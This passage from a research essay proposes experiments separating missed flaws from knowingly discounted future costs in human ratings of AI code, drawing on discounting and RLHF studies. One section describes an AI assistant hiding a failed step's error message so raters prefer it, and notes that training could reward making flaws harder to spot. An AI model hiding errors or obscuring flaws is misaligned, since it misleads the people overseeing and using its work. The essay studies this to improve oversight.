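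Working time is also hard to measure. Almost half of the participants in the two phases took breaks or interrupted their work, which made the automatic timings unreliable. Borg and colleagues asked for estimates to the nearest half hour, but that rounding could hide most of the 34 minutes that a flaw adds. Setting up the software also took time. One participant guessed that the code changes took less than five minutes of a 90-minute task. A pricing trial should provide a ready-made programming environment and record active working time.

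Borg and colleagues excluded solutions that failed the acceptance tests. In a trial of the copied setting, this would remove the developers the flaw delays most, because anyone who overlooks one of the copies will fail. The researcher should instead return the work with a customer complaint and keep counting the time until the developer has fixed it. Only a third of those assigned to the study's second phase submitted a valid solution. If a flaw makes more people quit, the times of those who finish will also understate the delay it causes.

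Suppose 20 developers change the minimum in the flawed version. Fifteen search for the setting's name and lose five minutes each compared with the sound version. The other five change only the checkout file and lose two hours each when customers complain. The median loss is five minutes, but the mean is about 34. The mean belongs in ΔC because it is the expected time lost when a developer gets the flawed version. A perfectly patient rater who pictured only the typical developer would count just five of those 34 minutes, and would appear to have a deferred-cost weight of 0.15.

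The amount of extra work a flaw causes also depends on the tools developers use later. Borg and colleagues banned AI in the second phase of their experiment, which they ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common. An agent could find all three copies of the minimum in seconds. A researcher who wants to measure the extra work for today's developers should let them use their normal tools and expect some flaws to add almost no work.

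The researcher can give each version of the memo to different office workers, along with the attachment and the bank's question, and time their replies. The time should include correcting the memo as well as searching for the source.

### Removing unintended differences

Small differences between versions can outweigh the flaw. In 2,500 human-labeled comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. Those answers also differed in other ways, but if formatting accounted for the whole effect and s were 1 per hour, a list would be worth 38 minutes of a rater's time, more than the total time lost to the copied setting.

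A language model that inserts the flaw may create such differences by accident. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected typing errors when asked to rewrite film reviews for an unrelated reason. To see how much this mattered, they chose a feature that should not affect a reward model's score, whether a review began with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that did. When they compared these reviews with versions rewritten once to begin with a consonant, starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score, because the rewriting had removed the errors.

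Their remedy is to rewrite twice. The model changes the feature and then changes it back, and the researcher compares the two rewrites. Both have been through the model, so both have lost their typing errors. In one example, the original review scored −7.6, while both rewrites scored −5.6. Across the experiment, the double rewrite correctly showed an effect close to zero. In the owner's code, the model would copy the setting into each file and then restore the shared setting, and the researcher would discard the original.

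Reber and colleagues prove that the method works on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature without interacting with it. The first assumption is doubtful for flaws, because a model removing a flaw may also tidy up other parts of the code, while a model inserting one may add a comment explaining what it did. The proof also doesn't guarantee that any single pair matches, since it only covers the average.

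When the flaw is only two lines long, as with the copied setting, it is safer for a person to make the edit and compare the files line by line. Double rewriting is more useful for prose, where changing one claim can affect the wording around it. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. People still need to read the results, because no automatic test can establish that two texts differ in only one respect.

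People can also insert the flaws. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as though they had found it in a code review. A study of deferred costs could use similar descriptions to collect informed delivery judgments, in which raters learn about the flaw before choosing.

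McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests the contractors had left no trivial clues, although larger models did better. A researcher building matched pairs could run the same test and examine the pairs a classifier gets right. If the classifier relies on comments or spacing, the pairs need revising.

OpenAI's contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Selecting deferred-cost flaws this way would be a mistake, because fewer raters would notice them and the resulting weight on later costs would partly reflect the selection.

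### Control pairs

Some pairs should have known answers or known timing, so that the researcher can interpret the other pairs' results. Three kinds are useful for the delivery example.

| Control pair | Difference between the versions | Expected choice | Likely reason for another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical quality | Equivalent wording in the comments | An even split | Raters favor a position on the screen or a style |
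| Obvious flaw | One version charges $6 on every order | Almost everyone picks the sound version | Raters aren't testing or reading the code |
| Equal cost at once | The copied setting, when the owner will raise the minimum to $60 this afternoon | Most pick the sound version | Raters miss the flaw, doubt its cost or don't care who pays |

The researcher should randomize which version appears on the left in each pair. Otherwise a habit of choosing the left version could look like a preference for flawed code.

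Researchers use the equal-cost pair to estimate the immediate weight, m, which they need to separate present bias from missed flaws, doubt and indifference. This pair uses the same files as the main pair, so its flaw is just as hard to notice. Only the date in the owner's request differs.

It is better to estimate the weight both with and without the raters who fail the obvious-flaw pair than to simply drop them. Developers train models on labels from inattentive raters too, so removing those raters would change what the estimate measures.

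### Whether inserted flaws resemble natural ones

These pairs show how raters treat a researcher's flaws, which may differ from the flaws AI models produce on their own. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs were, on average, more severe and harder to catch than natural bugs that human raters had found in ChatGPT's code. A critic model trained mostly on inserted bugs also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were less common among those bugs.

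The comparison with natural bugs is biased because it includes only bugs that someone had already caught, and many others escape notice. OpenAI's critic flagged problems in some ChatGPT answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". Other contractors who reviewed those answers with the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a substantial problem. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. Natural flaws may therefore be about as hard to spot as inserted ones, or harder.

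Matched pairs could also make flaws too easy to see. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that some features related differently to human choices in their constructed pairs than in ordinary training data. They suggest that isolating a feature may have made it more noticeable. When two versions of the owner's code differ in just two lines, a rater comparing them will look at those lines. Ordinary outputs differ almost everywhere, and few raters would check where each file gets its minimum.

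These problems mainly affect n, the share of raters who notice the flaw, and make it hard to estimate the total weight that deferred costs receive in real preference data. They matter less when comparing the same flaw at two dates, since roughly the same share of raters should notice it each time. An experiment with inserted flaws could therefore estimate the discount function reasonably well but estimate the weight of deferred costs in ordinary labels poorly.

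To improve the second estimate, the researcher can build some pairs in reverse, by finding an AI output with a natural flaw and repairing only that flaw. If raters give similar weights to natural and inserted flaws of the same type, the objection is much weaker for that type. Newer models can also supply natural flaws. When Improta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a benchmark of issue-prone functions, static analysis still found defects in its code for about two-thirds of them.

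Coppola and colleagues registered a design that could supply both natural flaws and realistic follow-on changes. They will return old projects to their state before a developer fixed an issue, and have an agent write its own fix. Each project's history also contains the changes that people later made to the same code. A researcher could repair a flaw in the agent's fix, give the flawed and repaired versions to new developers, and ask them to make the next change in the project's history, which nobody invented to expose the flaw.

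Costs spread across a large program would still be hard to study this way. The extra computing cost at Google came from thousands of functions, and the waste in any one of them may be too small for a rater to care about or a researcher to price. A pair of whole programs could include enough waste to matter, but raters would need far longer to judge them, and the researcher would have to keep much more equal between the two.

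## Changing when the cost falls and who pays it

Once researchers have a matched pair and know how many hours of rework its flaw causes, they can change when that rework is needed without changing the outputs. The two price-file scripts suit this well because script A breaks only when a supplier inserts a new column. The owner can say in the request that this will happen this afternoon, in a week, in a month or in six months. Script A then needs four hours of rework on that date, while script B needs none but takes longer to set up.

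### The same rework on four dates

Every rater reads about the flaw, the four hours of rework and the date before choosing, so these are informed delivery judgments. The researcher randomly assigns each rater one of the four dates and varies the extra set-up time for script B. If raters split evenly between the scripts when script B takes 1.2 hours longer to set up, the rework has a weight of 0.3 (1.2 / 4).

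A study that used only the six-month date would measure that weight without showing the reason for it. In the table, three illustrative groups of raters all give the rework a weight of 0.30 at six months, for different reasons.

| Raters | Today | One week | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care little about the owner's time, but don't discount | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Discount steadily at 139% a year | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
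| Halve any cost that isn't immediate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The six-month weight alone would give all three groups an implied discount rate of 241% a year. With weights for four dates, dividing each by the weight for today gives the discount function, d(t). At six months, d(t) is 1 for the raters who don't discount and 0.5 for the others. It falls to 0.5 gradually for the steady discounters, but within a week for the present-biased raters.

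If s is 1 per hour, lowering the weight by 0.1 raises the share of raters who choose script A by about ten percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that change requires roughly 390 raters per date if each makes one choice.

Asking each rater about all four dates would require fewer people, but raters who see several dates may feel their answers should differ. A compromise is to show the dates in random order and check the results against each rater's first answer. Having several answers per person also helps guard against an averaging error. If half the raters don't discount and the other half halve the weight they give the cost with each month of delay, the average weight, relative to today's, is 0.75 after one month and 0.51 after six. The average curve drops steeply and then flattens, as under hyperbolic discounting, even though each rater's discount rate is constant.

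### A survey of software developers

No published study seems to have used this design with AI outputs. The nearest precedent is *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed 33 developers at two Greek companies about how they would spend a spare week. They could build a planned feature or install a software library with a 60% chance of saving effort over the project's duration. For projects of one, two, three, four, five and ten years, the developers gave the smallest saving, in days, that would make them choose the library.

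Developers generally asked for larger savings on longer projects. Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (*Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, 2019) summarize the result as a 70% discount for moving from one year to two and roughly 40% for moving from four years to five. They repeated the survey with 129 professionals and students, whose answers ranged from 1 to 700 days.

Impatience may have little to do with these figures. The library saves time throughout the project, so it can save more on a longer one. One developer wrote that the library must make up for the time spent on it "at least over every year". A perfectly patient developer who wanted to save ten days a year would answer 10 days for a one-year project, 20 for two years and 50 for five. The researchers calculated the rate as ln(F/P)/t, where P is the answer for one year, F is the answer for the longer project and t is the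 difference in years. These answers give rates of 69% and 40%, almost exactly the reported ones.

The replication's results fit this reading too. Fagerholm and colleagues scored each person by the area under their discount curve, with 9 meaning no discounting. Someone who wants ten days a year scores 2.43. *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* reports median scores of 2.43 in Germany and 9 in the UK, and of 2.46 for people with narrow professional experience and 9 for those with the broadest. Fagerholm and colleagues conclude that people with broader experience discount less, but those people may simply have answered in total days while others thought in days per year.

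A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by stating the total hours of rework and a single date. The survey also couldn't have shown what happens in the first week or month, when present bias matters most, because its shortest project lasted a year.

Becker and colleagues report that people show lower discount rates when they fill in a blank than when they choose between two options. Preference labels are choices, so a study of raters should use choices too. It should also offer the same range of set-up times for every date, since the range can affect the answers.

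### Moving both dates

In the design so far, the extra set-up for script B always happens today. Another group of raters can judge a version in which the owner won't install either script for a month, and the supplier inserts the column a month after that. The set-up and the rework are still a month apart, but neither is immediate.

A rater who will do all the work themselves, with β = 0.75 and a monthly δ of 0.9, gives rework next month a weight of 0.675. They would accept up to 2.7 hours of extra set-up today to avoid four hours of that rework. If the set-up and the rework both happen a month later, β applies equally to both and cancels out. The weight of rework relative to set-up rises to 0.9, so the rater would accept up to 3.6 hours. A steady discounter with a monthly δ of 0.675 would accept 2.7 hours in both cases.

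Dividing 2.7 by 3.6 gives 0.75, the value of β. If script B takes three hours longer to set up than script A, the present-biased rater picks A when the set-up is today and B when it is a month away.

### Who does the rework

A low weight may also mean that a hired annotator doesn't mind someone else losing four hours. To measure this, the researcher can tell some raters that they will do the rework themselves, and others that Maria, who runs the shop, will do it. The remaining raters learn only that the script will need four hours of rework. The results might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

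| Who does the rework | Weight today | Weight in one month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Maria | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Not stated | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

These raters discount a month's delay by 20% no matter who does the work, and the other differences come from how much they care about that person's time. If the value in the last row were 0.15 instead of 0.30, delay would matter more when the person was described vaguely, and the researcher could no longer treat concern for others and discounting as separate factors.

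The rater should do the extra set-up in all three groups. If Maria did both the set-up and the rework, a rater who counted her time at 40% of their own would discount both equally. They would make the same trade-off as a rater who cared more about her, only less consistently. In ordinary annotation the user usually does both, so indifference to the user can't by itself explain a low weight on later rework. It can when the flawed output also benefits the rater, for example by being quicker to read.

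Amanatidis and colleagues found that developers recommended repairing technical debt (shortcuts in code that make later changes harder) more readily when the code belonged to someone else's project. Becker and colleagues, who describe this study, suggest that people may find it harder to imagine the effort of a repair they won't have to make. Raters might similarly recommend script B too readily if somebody else had to set it up.

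### Experiments with real work

The surest way to convince raters that they will do the rework is to have them do it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger offer a model for this in *Working Over Time* (2013; journal version 2015). They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment with two kinds of dull task, transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, which took about 50 seconds each.

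In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. Each task they added to week 2 removed between half a task and one and a half tasks from week 3, depending on the exchange rate. In week 2 they divided the tasks again, now with some of the work due that day. The researchers then picked one of these decisions at random, and participants had to carry it out.

Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so choices about work didn't affect when the money arrived. Participants also had to complete ten tasks of each job every week before doing anything else. This gave them experience of the work and meant they couldn't avoid logging in by moving all their tasks to another week.

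In Augenblick and colleagues' main analysis, 80 people assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when deciding in advance, and 24.1 when deciding on the day. The researchers estimated β at 0.888 for work and 0.974 for money, which participants also divided between dates. People who were more present-biased about work weren't noticeably more present-biased about money (the correlation was −0.05). Asking raters about dollars is therefore a poor substitute for asking about hours of rework.

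Participants might have postponed tasks for reasons other than present bias, such as an unexpectedly busy day. In week 4, the researchers offered them a free way to make their advance decisions more likely to count, and 59% took it. In week 2, those people had cut their planned work by an average of 3.6 tasks when the day came, compared with 0.9 for the others. This supports present bias as the explanation, because people who expect to put work off have a reason to commit to their advance decisions.

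The experiment provides much less information about steady discounting, because the two work dates were always seven days apart. The estimated daily discount factor was 1.000, with a standard error of 0.004. Compounded over six months, the 95% confidence interval implies a weight between about a quarter and four. A study of raters needs longer delays to estimate the daily factor precisely.

The random draw that decides which choice counts may also have weakened the measured bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days before the work with choices made just before it. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect. If each of a rater's choices has only a small chance of counting, the rater may treat even today's work as remote.

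To adapt the method, researchers could replace the four hours with a smaller job. Raters who chose script B would type in column headings today, and those who chose script A would correct wrong totals on the due date. Raters would get a fixed bonus at the end. Twelve of the 102 Berkeley participants left before the end of the seven weeks, and a six-month study would probably lose more. If those who dread the rework leave first, the remaining raters will seem too patient. Real work is most practical for delays of up to about a month.

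### Doubt that grows with delay

A distant cost can also seem less likely, and we can't distinguish that doubt from discounting by looking at choices alone. The owner's request can therefore state that the supplier has confirmed the date. Becker and colleagues similarly gave the 60% chance in their survey so that developers wouldn't add their own doubts.

The owner might also discard script A before it breaks. Spinellis et al. (2021) analyzed 89 code repositories and found that the median line of code lasts about 2.4 years before someone changes or deletes it. If a perfectly patient rater expected script A to disappear at a constant rate with the same median lifetime, rework in six months would have a weight of 0.87, and the rater would seem to discount at 29% a year.

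New lines are more likely to change than old ones. A rater who knew this would have a high apparent discount rate at short delays and a lower one at long delays, like a hyperbolic discounter.

Whether AI-written code lasts longer than human code depends on how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that, within the same repositories, developers changed lines from AI agents at about 0.83 times the rate for human lines. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes another study in which human contributions more often survived the first three weeks intact, though the differences were small. Raters may believe that either kind of code lasts longer, so the owner's request should state that the script will stay in use, unchanged, until the supplier's date. Moving both dates also helps, because script A is then a month old when it breaks in either version.

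### Errors that look like impatience

Even raters who are certain of the cost may find it hard to weigh. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested whether this difficulty alone could produce hyperbolic choices. Its 500 participants chose between a later payment of about $40 to $52 and smaller amounts sooner, with delays of up to seven years. They also did tasks that kept the arithmetic but removed the delay. Instead of $50 in 12 months, a task might offer $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time, and paid immediately. This is worth $30.64, and anyone who values it differently stands to lose money.

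Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. Their apparent annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year in the tasks with real delays, and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, in the no-delay tasks. Fitting the beta-delta model to the no-delay tasks gave β = 0.85, which economists would normally take as strong evidence of present bias.

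The 86% compares the sizes of two patterns. It doesn't prove that errors cause 86% of hyperbolic discounting, since people might react to a delay without calculating anything. However, people's answers to the no-delay tasks predicted their answers about real delays, with a correlation of 0.34.

In a separate experiment, Enke and colleagues asked 645 people how sure they were of each valuation and had them answer some questions twice. When people were sure and consistent, the decline in impatience was only 10% as large as in the other choices. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors account for at least 90% of this decline. This comparison is weaker than a randomized one, since people who feel sure may differ in other ways, but it supports the same conclusion.

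They then made the questions harder, for example by writing $40 as a sum to work out, and set a 25-second time limit. Choices became more hyperbolic. A rater who has a few minutes to read two scripts and weigh a cost six months away may face similar difficulty.

Moving both dates largely avoids the problem because the delay between them stays the same length. When Enke and colleagues pushed both payments back by four to six months, apparent annual impatience fell by 4.2 percentage points, as present bias would predict. The equivalent change in the no-delay tasks raised it by 3.8 points, so errors can't explain the fall, though the fall was much smaller than you would expect from the curve across delays. For raters, too, moving both dates tests present bias better than the curve across the four dates does.

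These experiments used money and food vouchers. Augenblick and colleagues found more present bias for work than for money, so errors may account for a smaller share of hyperbolic choices about rework.

### A no-delay control for the scripts

To check for such errors with AI outputs, a researcher needs a cost that shrinks in steps without delay. Suppose the supplier inserts the column this afternoon, and the damage would take the rater four hours to fix by hand. Before starting, the rater can run a repair tool that removes 10% of the remaining work each time. One run corresponds to a month of discounting at δ = 0.9, and six runs to six months. The researcher tells the rater the number of runs but not the hours left, which are 3.6 after one run and 2.1 after six.

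Suppose, for illustration, that raters choose as though 3.0 hours remained after one run and 2.4 after six. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.60, and fitting the beta-delta model to them gives β = 0.78 and δ = 0.96, even though all the work happens today. If the groups with real delays also produced a β of about 0.78, their curve would provide no evidence of present bias. A much lower β would suggest that raters were reacting to the delay itself.

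The tool's percentage should roughly match the discounting that raters show with real delays. Enke and colleagues chose 4% because it matched the monthly discounting they found in choices with real delays. A pilot study could estimate the percentage for rework.

Another group of raters could see the remaining hours already calculated. If their choices match 3.6 and 2.1 hours while the original group's do not, the original group had trouble with the arithmetic. If both groups make the same errors, raters may be ignoring the rework.

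## Telling missed flaws apart from costs that raters knowingly discount

In the timing experiments, every rater reads about the flaw before choosing, but raters who produce ordinary preference labels aren't told about it. A researcher can estimate how much of the low weight in those labels comes from missed flaws by comparing raters who know about the flaw with raters who have to find it themselves. No published study seems to have done this for deferred costs in AI outputs, so this design is a proposal and its figures are illustrative.

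### Three groups of raters

The researcher randomly assigns raters to three groups and shows everyone the same two price-file scripts, which this time take equally long to set up. The first group sees only the request and the scripts, so its choices are ordinary delivery judgments. The second group also reads in a note that script A takes the price from the fifth column, that a supplier will insert a new column in three months, and that the owner will then need four hours of rework. The third group reads the same note with the insertion moved to this afternoon.

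| Group | Share choosing script B | Log-odds of choosing B | Weight, relative to the same cost today | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 52% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1,100% |
| Knows of rework in three months | 64% | 0.58 | 0.45 | 315% |
| Knows of rework today | 78% | 1.27 | 1.00 | n/a |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share choosing B divided by the share choosing A. Under the logistic choice model, two scripts that are equally good when delivered have log-odds of s·w·ΔC. Since s and ΔC are the same in every group, dividing a group's log-odds by the third group's gives the ratio of their weights, w.

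An analyst who had only the unaided labels and attributed everything to impatience would report a discount rate of 1,100% a year. Among raters who know about the flaw, the rate is 315%, so missed flaws account for about 70% of the first figure. The remaining 315% may still include factors other than impatience, such as doubt that the supplier will keep to its date.

The third group serves the same purpose as the equal-cost control pair. If s is 1 per hour, these raters count an hour of the owner's rework today as 0.32 of an hour of their own time, and delay can't explain that lower weight because the rework happens today.

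The unaided effect is only two percentage points, so it is especially important to check that raters split evenly when neither script has a later cost, as with the one-day sale. If 52% also choose script B when the owner will delete both scripts tomorrow, there is no sign that anyone noticed the flaw.

### Estimating how many raters noticed

Suppose that a share n of unaided raters notice the flaw and then choose as the second group does, while the rest split evenly. Then

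0.52 = 0.64n + 0.50(1 − n)

and n is 0.02/0.14, or about 14%.

Noticing here means both seeing that script A depends on the fifth column and foreseeing the rework. Some raters may see the dependence but never imagine that a supplier would move the column. To test for this, the researcher can tell a fourth group only that the supplier will insert a column in three months. If 57% of them choose script B, half the group has connected the change with script A. The increase from 14% to 50% would consist of people who see the problem once they have a reason to look, and people who had already seen it but doubted that it would matter.

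The 14% figure holds only if raters who notice a flaw unaided are otherwise like everyone else. They are probably more careful, and careful people may also care more about later costs. If these raters chose script B 80% of the time, n would be only 7%.

The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 raters in each group, the 95% confidence interval for n runs from zero to about 37%. Narrowing it to plus or minus five points would take about 20,000 raters per group, or about 5,000 if the flaw were serious enough that 78% of informed raters avoided it.

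### The lightbulb experiments

The closest precedent is Allcott and Taubinsky's (2015) *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, which investigated why Americans kept buying incandescent lightbulbs when a compact fluorescent bulb would save them about $40 over its life. Participants in an online experiment were given $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and four incandescent ones at 15 different combinations of prices. They then read two screens of information and made the same 15 choices again. Participants received the bulbs from one of their 30 choices, picked at random, and kept the rest of the money.

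The treatment group saw one screen showing that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one. The control group read about the number of bulbs in American buildings and sales trends. The final sample was 1,533 people, weighted to represent the country.

The cost information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescent pack, by an average of $2.30. When the two packages had the same price, about 77% of the informed participants chose the fluorescent, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The other 23% chose the incandescent pack after reading that it would cost them $40 more.

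Impatience may not explain the choices of that 23%, because people also disliked fluorescent bulbs for other reasons, such as their slow warm-up and the mercury in them. The evidence on discounting is mixed. Participants who discounted hypothetical payments less steeply wanted the fluorescent bulb more, but those with more present bias did not want it less once Allcott and Taubinsky had accounted for other characteristics. The experiment also had no equivalent of the third group of raters, in which participants would have paid the electricity bill immediately, so it can't show how much of the remaining preference for incandescent bulbs came from delay.

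Asking the same people before and after disclosure lets the researcher see how much each person changes, which comparing separate groups does not. About 36% of the treatment group raised their valuation of the fluorescent bulb by between $1 and $10, while about 90% of the control group changed theirs by $2 or less. Market shares alone can be misleading when people differ this much. At prices just below the market level, the information had the same effect on the fluorescent bulb's market share as a 94-cent price cut, but among people who had been close to indifferent at those prices, it raised the average valuation by $2.11.

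To adapt this to the scripts, a researcher could ask each rater how much extra set-up time they would accept for script B, show them the note about the supplier, and ask again. A rater who moves from zero to 1.8 hours (0.45 × 4) probably missed the flaw at first, while one who says 1.8 hours both times had probably noticed it. If the answer stays at zero, the rater gives no weight to the rework even when informed, so the answers don't show whether they had seen the flaw earlier.

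People may also stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Allcott and Taubinsky had some participants skip the first round of choices, and found that their later choices matched those of participants who had answered twice.

People can read a note without understanding it. Each information screen ended with a quiz question, and 64% of the treatment group correctly typed on the first try that the difference in cost was $40. In a survey after the experiment, about 30% of them gave the electricity savings shown on the screen, and the information had a 34% larger effect on this group. If many "informed" raters have not understood the note, the 64% share choosing script B is too low and the estimate of n is too high. A study of raters should also test their understanding, and report results with and without those who fail.

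Allcott and Taubinsky ran a second experiment in four large home-improvement stores, where research assistants used a tablet to show some shoppers what light bulbs cost to run. Among 793 shoppers who bought suitable bulbs, the information raised the fluorescent share by 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −5.0 to 5.8. An extra 20% discount raised it by about ten points, so these shoppers were willing to switch. They may have already known the running costs from displays in the aisle, or lost track of them among hundreds of products. Similarly, a note about one flaw may affect raters less during a long day's work than when it is the main thing on the screen.

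### Ignorance and impatience as rival explanations

Researchers who infer preferences from behavior have treated false beliefs and steep discounting as competing explanations of the same choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a program that calculates how probable a person's actions would be under many combinations of what they like, what they believe and how steeply they discount. The program then uses Bayes' rule to find the most plausible combinations.

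One test of the program used a character who walks around a small map looking for lunch. In one episode, the character takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe instead of a shorter one that passes a donut store. A hyperbolic discounter who foresees being tempted by the donuts would do this, but so would someone who set out for a noodle shop on the longer route, found it closed and settled for the cafe.

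Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the character's behavior. The 71 people who saw one of two such episodes without knowing what the character knew mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more than temptation, and the program's output showed the same pattern. Another 120 people had seen the character go to the cafe twice before and learned that it knew the facts. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation. The earlier visits may have contributed to this difference, but discounting is easier to believe in once ignorance is ruled out.

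The same reasoning applies to the two scripts. One explanation of the unaided 52% is that all raters notice the flaw and give the rework a weight of 0.06. Another is that 14% notice it and give the rework a weight of 0.45. Both predict 52% for unaided raters, but for informed raters the first predicts 52% and the second 64%. If 64 out of 100 informed raters choose script B, the odds in favor of the second explanation rise by a factor of about 19.

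Whether raters miss a flaw or knowingly discount its cost matters for training. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes raters who see only part of what an AI did. In its model, raters form beliefs about the unseen part and prefer the output with the higher expected reward under those beliefs. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and hides the error message from a failed step. A rater who takes the lack of an error message as a good sign prefers this output to a log that shows the error, and training then rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

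Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater. If training on such labels leads to behavior worse than the best available, the AI is making its work look better than it is, giving up some real value to make a good impression, or both.

A model gains little by hiding a flaw that raters would notice and mostly ignore. With a weight of 0.06, revealing the fifth-column problem would lower script A's vote share by only two points. With a weight of 0.45, it would lower it by 14, so a model would gain more by learning to make the flaw harder to spot. Telling raters about flaws would remove this incentive, but it wouldn't make them more patient.

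Some researchers hope to correct the labels afterwards instead. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes estimating what raters believed they saw and treating their ratings as judgments of that. In one example it discusses, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, but evaluators watching on video thought it had grasped the ball. The evaluators' approval shows that they like grasping, so a developer who knew of their mistake could reward grasping and not hovering.

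This works only if raters' beliefs vary enough. In Lang and Forré's model, a judgment is a sum over features of the output, with each feature's value multiplied by how strongly the rater believes it is present. If no unaided rater believes that script A will need rework, the value they place on rework is multiplied by zero in every label, and no correction can recover it. The informed groups provide the needed variation because they believe the script will need four hours of rework.

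Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, take another approach to separating goals from beliefs. They score a clip of behavior by adding the rewards within it to the rater's estimate of the rewards that will follow. In a simulation, two people want a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, but one wrongly believes it can pass through walls. The two people make different choices, but the method recovers the same goal from both, using roughly 15,000 comparisons from each.

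For the scripts, the rework comes after the clip ends, so ignorance and impatience both affect the rater's estimate of what will follow, and the method can't tell them apart. Marklund and Van Roy note that this estimate cancels out when two clips end in the same situation. A researcher could therefore show raters a recording of each script that continues through the supplier's change and any repair, until both scripts work again. If raters still give little weight to four hours of rework that they have watched and know is three months away, they can't have missed it.

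### Other ways to find out what raters noticed

A simple check is to ask raters, after they choose, to list any problems that either script might cause later. The researcher should take the scripts off the screen first, or the question will prompt raters to look for flaws they had missed.

Some raters will forget to mention a flaw they saw, so the researcher can also offer a list of possible flaws to tick, including some that neither script has. Suppose 20% tick the fifth-column problem and 8% tick an invented one. If raters who missed the real flaw tick it as often as the invented one, then 0.20 = n + 0.08(1 − n), and n, the share who noticed the flaw, is 13%. This is close to the 14% estimated from the choices, which relies on different assumptions.

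The lists also show which raters saw the flaw and chose script A anyway, which is the most direct evidence that they knowingly accepted it. The lists are less reliable for raters who chose script B, because someone who picked it for its layout may think of the fifth column only when looking for a reason for the choice.

Confidence ratings can help if raters estimate how likely the later problem is. A rater who chooses script A and gives a 2% chance that it will need rework has probably missed the flaw, while one who chooses it and gives a 90% chance has accepted the rework. Paying raters for accurate forecasts would give them a reason to think about this number. Their confidence in the choice itself is less informative, because someone who misses the flaw and sees no difference between the scripts may feel as unsure as someone who sees the flaw but thinks another advantage exactly offsets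 it.

The researcher can also vary how long raters have. Annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues took about seven minutes to compare two answers, so the researcher could set limits of one minute, seven minutes and half an hour. If the share of unaided raters choosing script B rose from 50% to 52% to 57% as the limit increased, while informed raters stayed at 64%, the estimate of n would rise from zero to 14% to 50%.

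If extra time also moved the informed raters toward script B, haste would be affecting both whether people notice the rework and how they weigh it. It may have affected how people weighed their options in Enke and colleagues' timed experiment. There is also evidence that hurried people miss flaws. Lang and Forré cite work by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate answers and programs.

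### When disclosure does more than inform

A note about the flaw may change raters' choices even if it tells them nothing new. It draws their attention to the four hours of rework just as they choose, and it suggests that the researcher wants them to choose script B, which economists call a demand effect. If either effect is large, some of the rise from 52% to 64% isn't due to raters learning about a flaw they had missed.

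One experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* shows why this is a serious concern. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple game, then compared clips of a vehicle making deliveries in it. Some saw the total score earned in each clip, and others saw how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible play. Nobody told them to use these numbers. Each group's choices still agreed more closely with the numbers it saw than did the choices of a control group of 42 people who saw no numbers.

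The display gave participants no new facts about the game, since they could in principle have worked out both numbers from the rules. It saved them some difficult arithmetic, which may explain part of the change, but it may also have made one way of judging the clips seem correct. Raters who see "four hours" next to script A could respond in the same way.

A note about one flaw might also make raters suspect others. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people a video of a self-driving car that either drove well or drifted across lanes and crashed. Participants then chose between faster and more cautious drives, all of them legal. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, each group had only 46 people, and neither group differed significantly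 from people who had watched no video. The analysis also included only answers in which participants reported extreme confidence. Still, the result fits the idea that people judge an AI's output partly by what they expect the AI to do next.

Placebo notes can measure these side effects. Another group of raters reads that script A takes the price from the fifth column, in the same words as before, but also that the supplier has confirmed it will never change its files. The flaw is just as visible and the hint just as strong, but the flaw will cause no problems later. If the share choosing script B rises above the unaided 52%, the increase is an estimate of the side effects.

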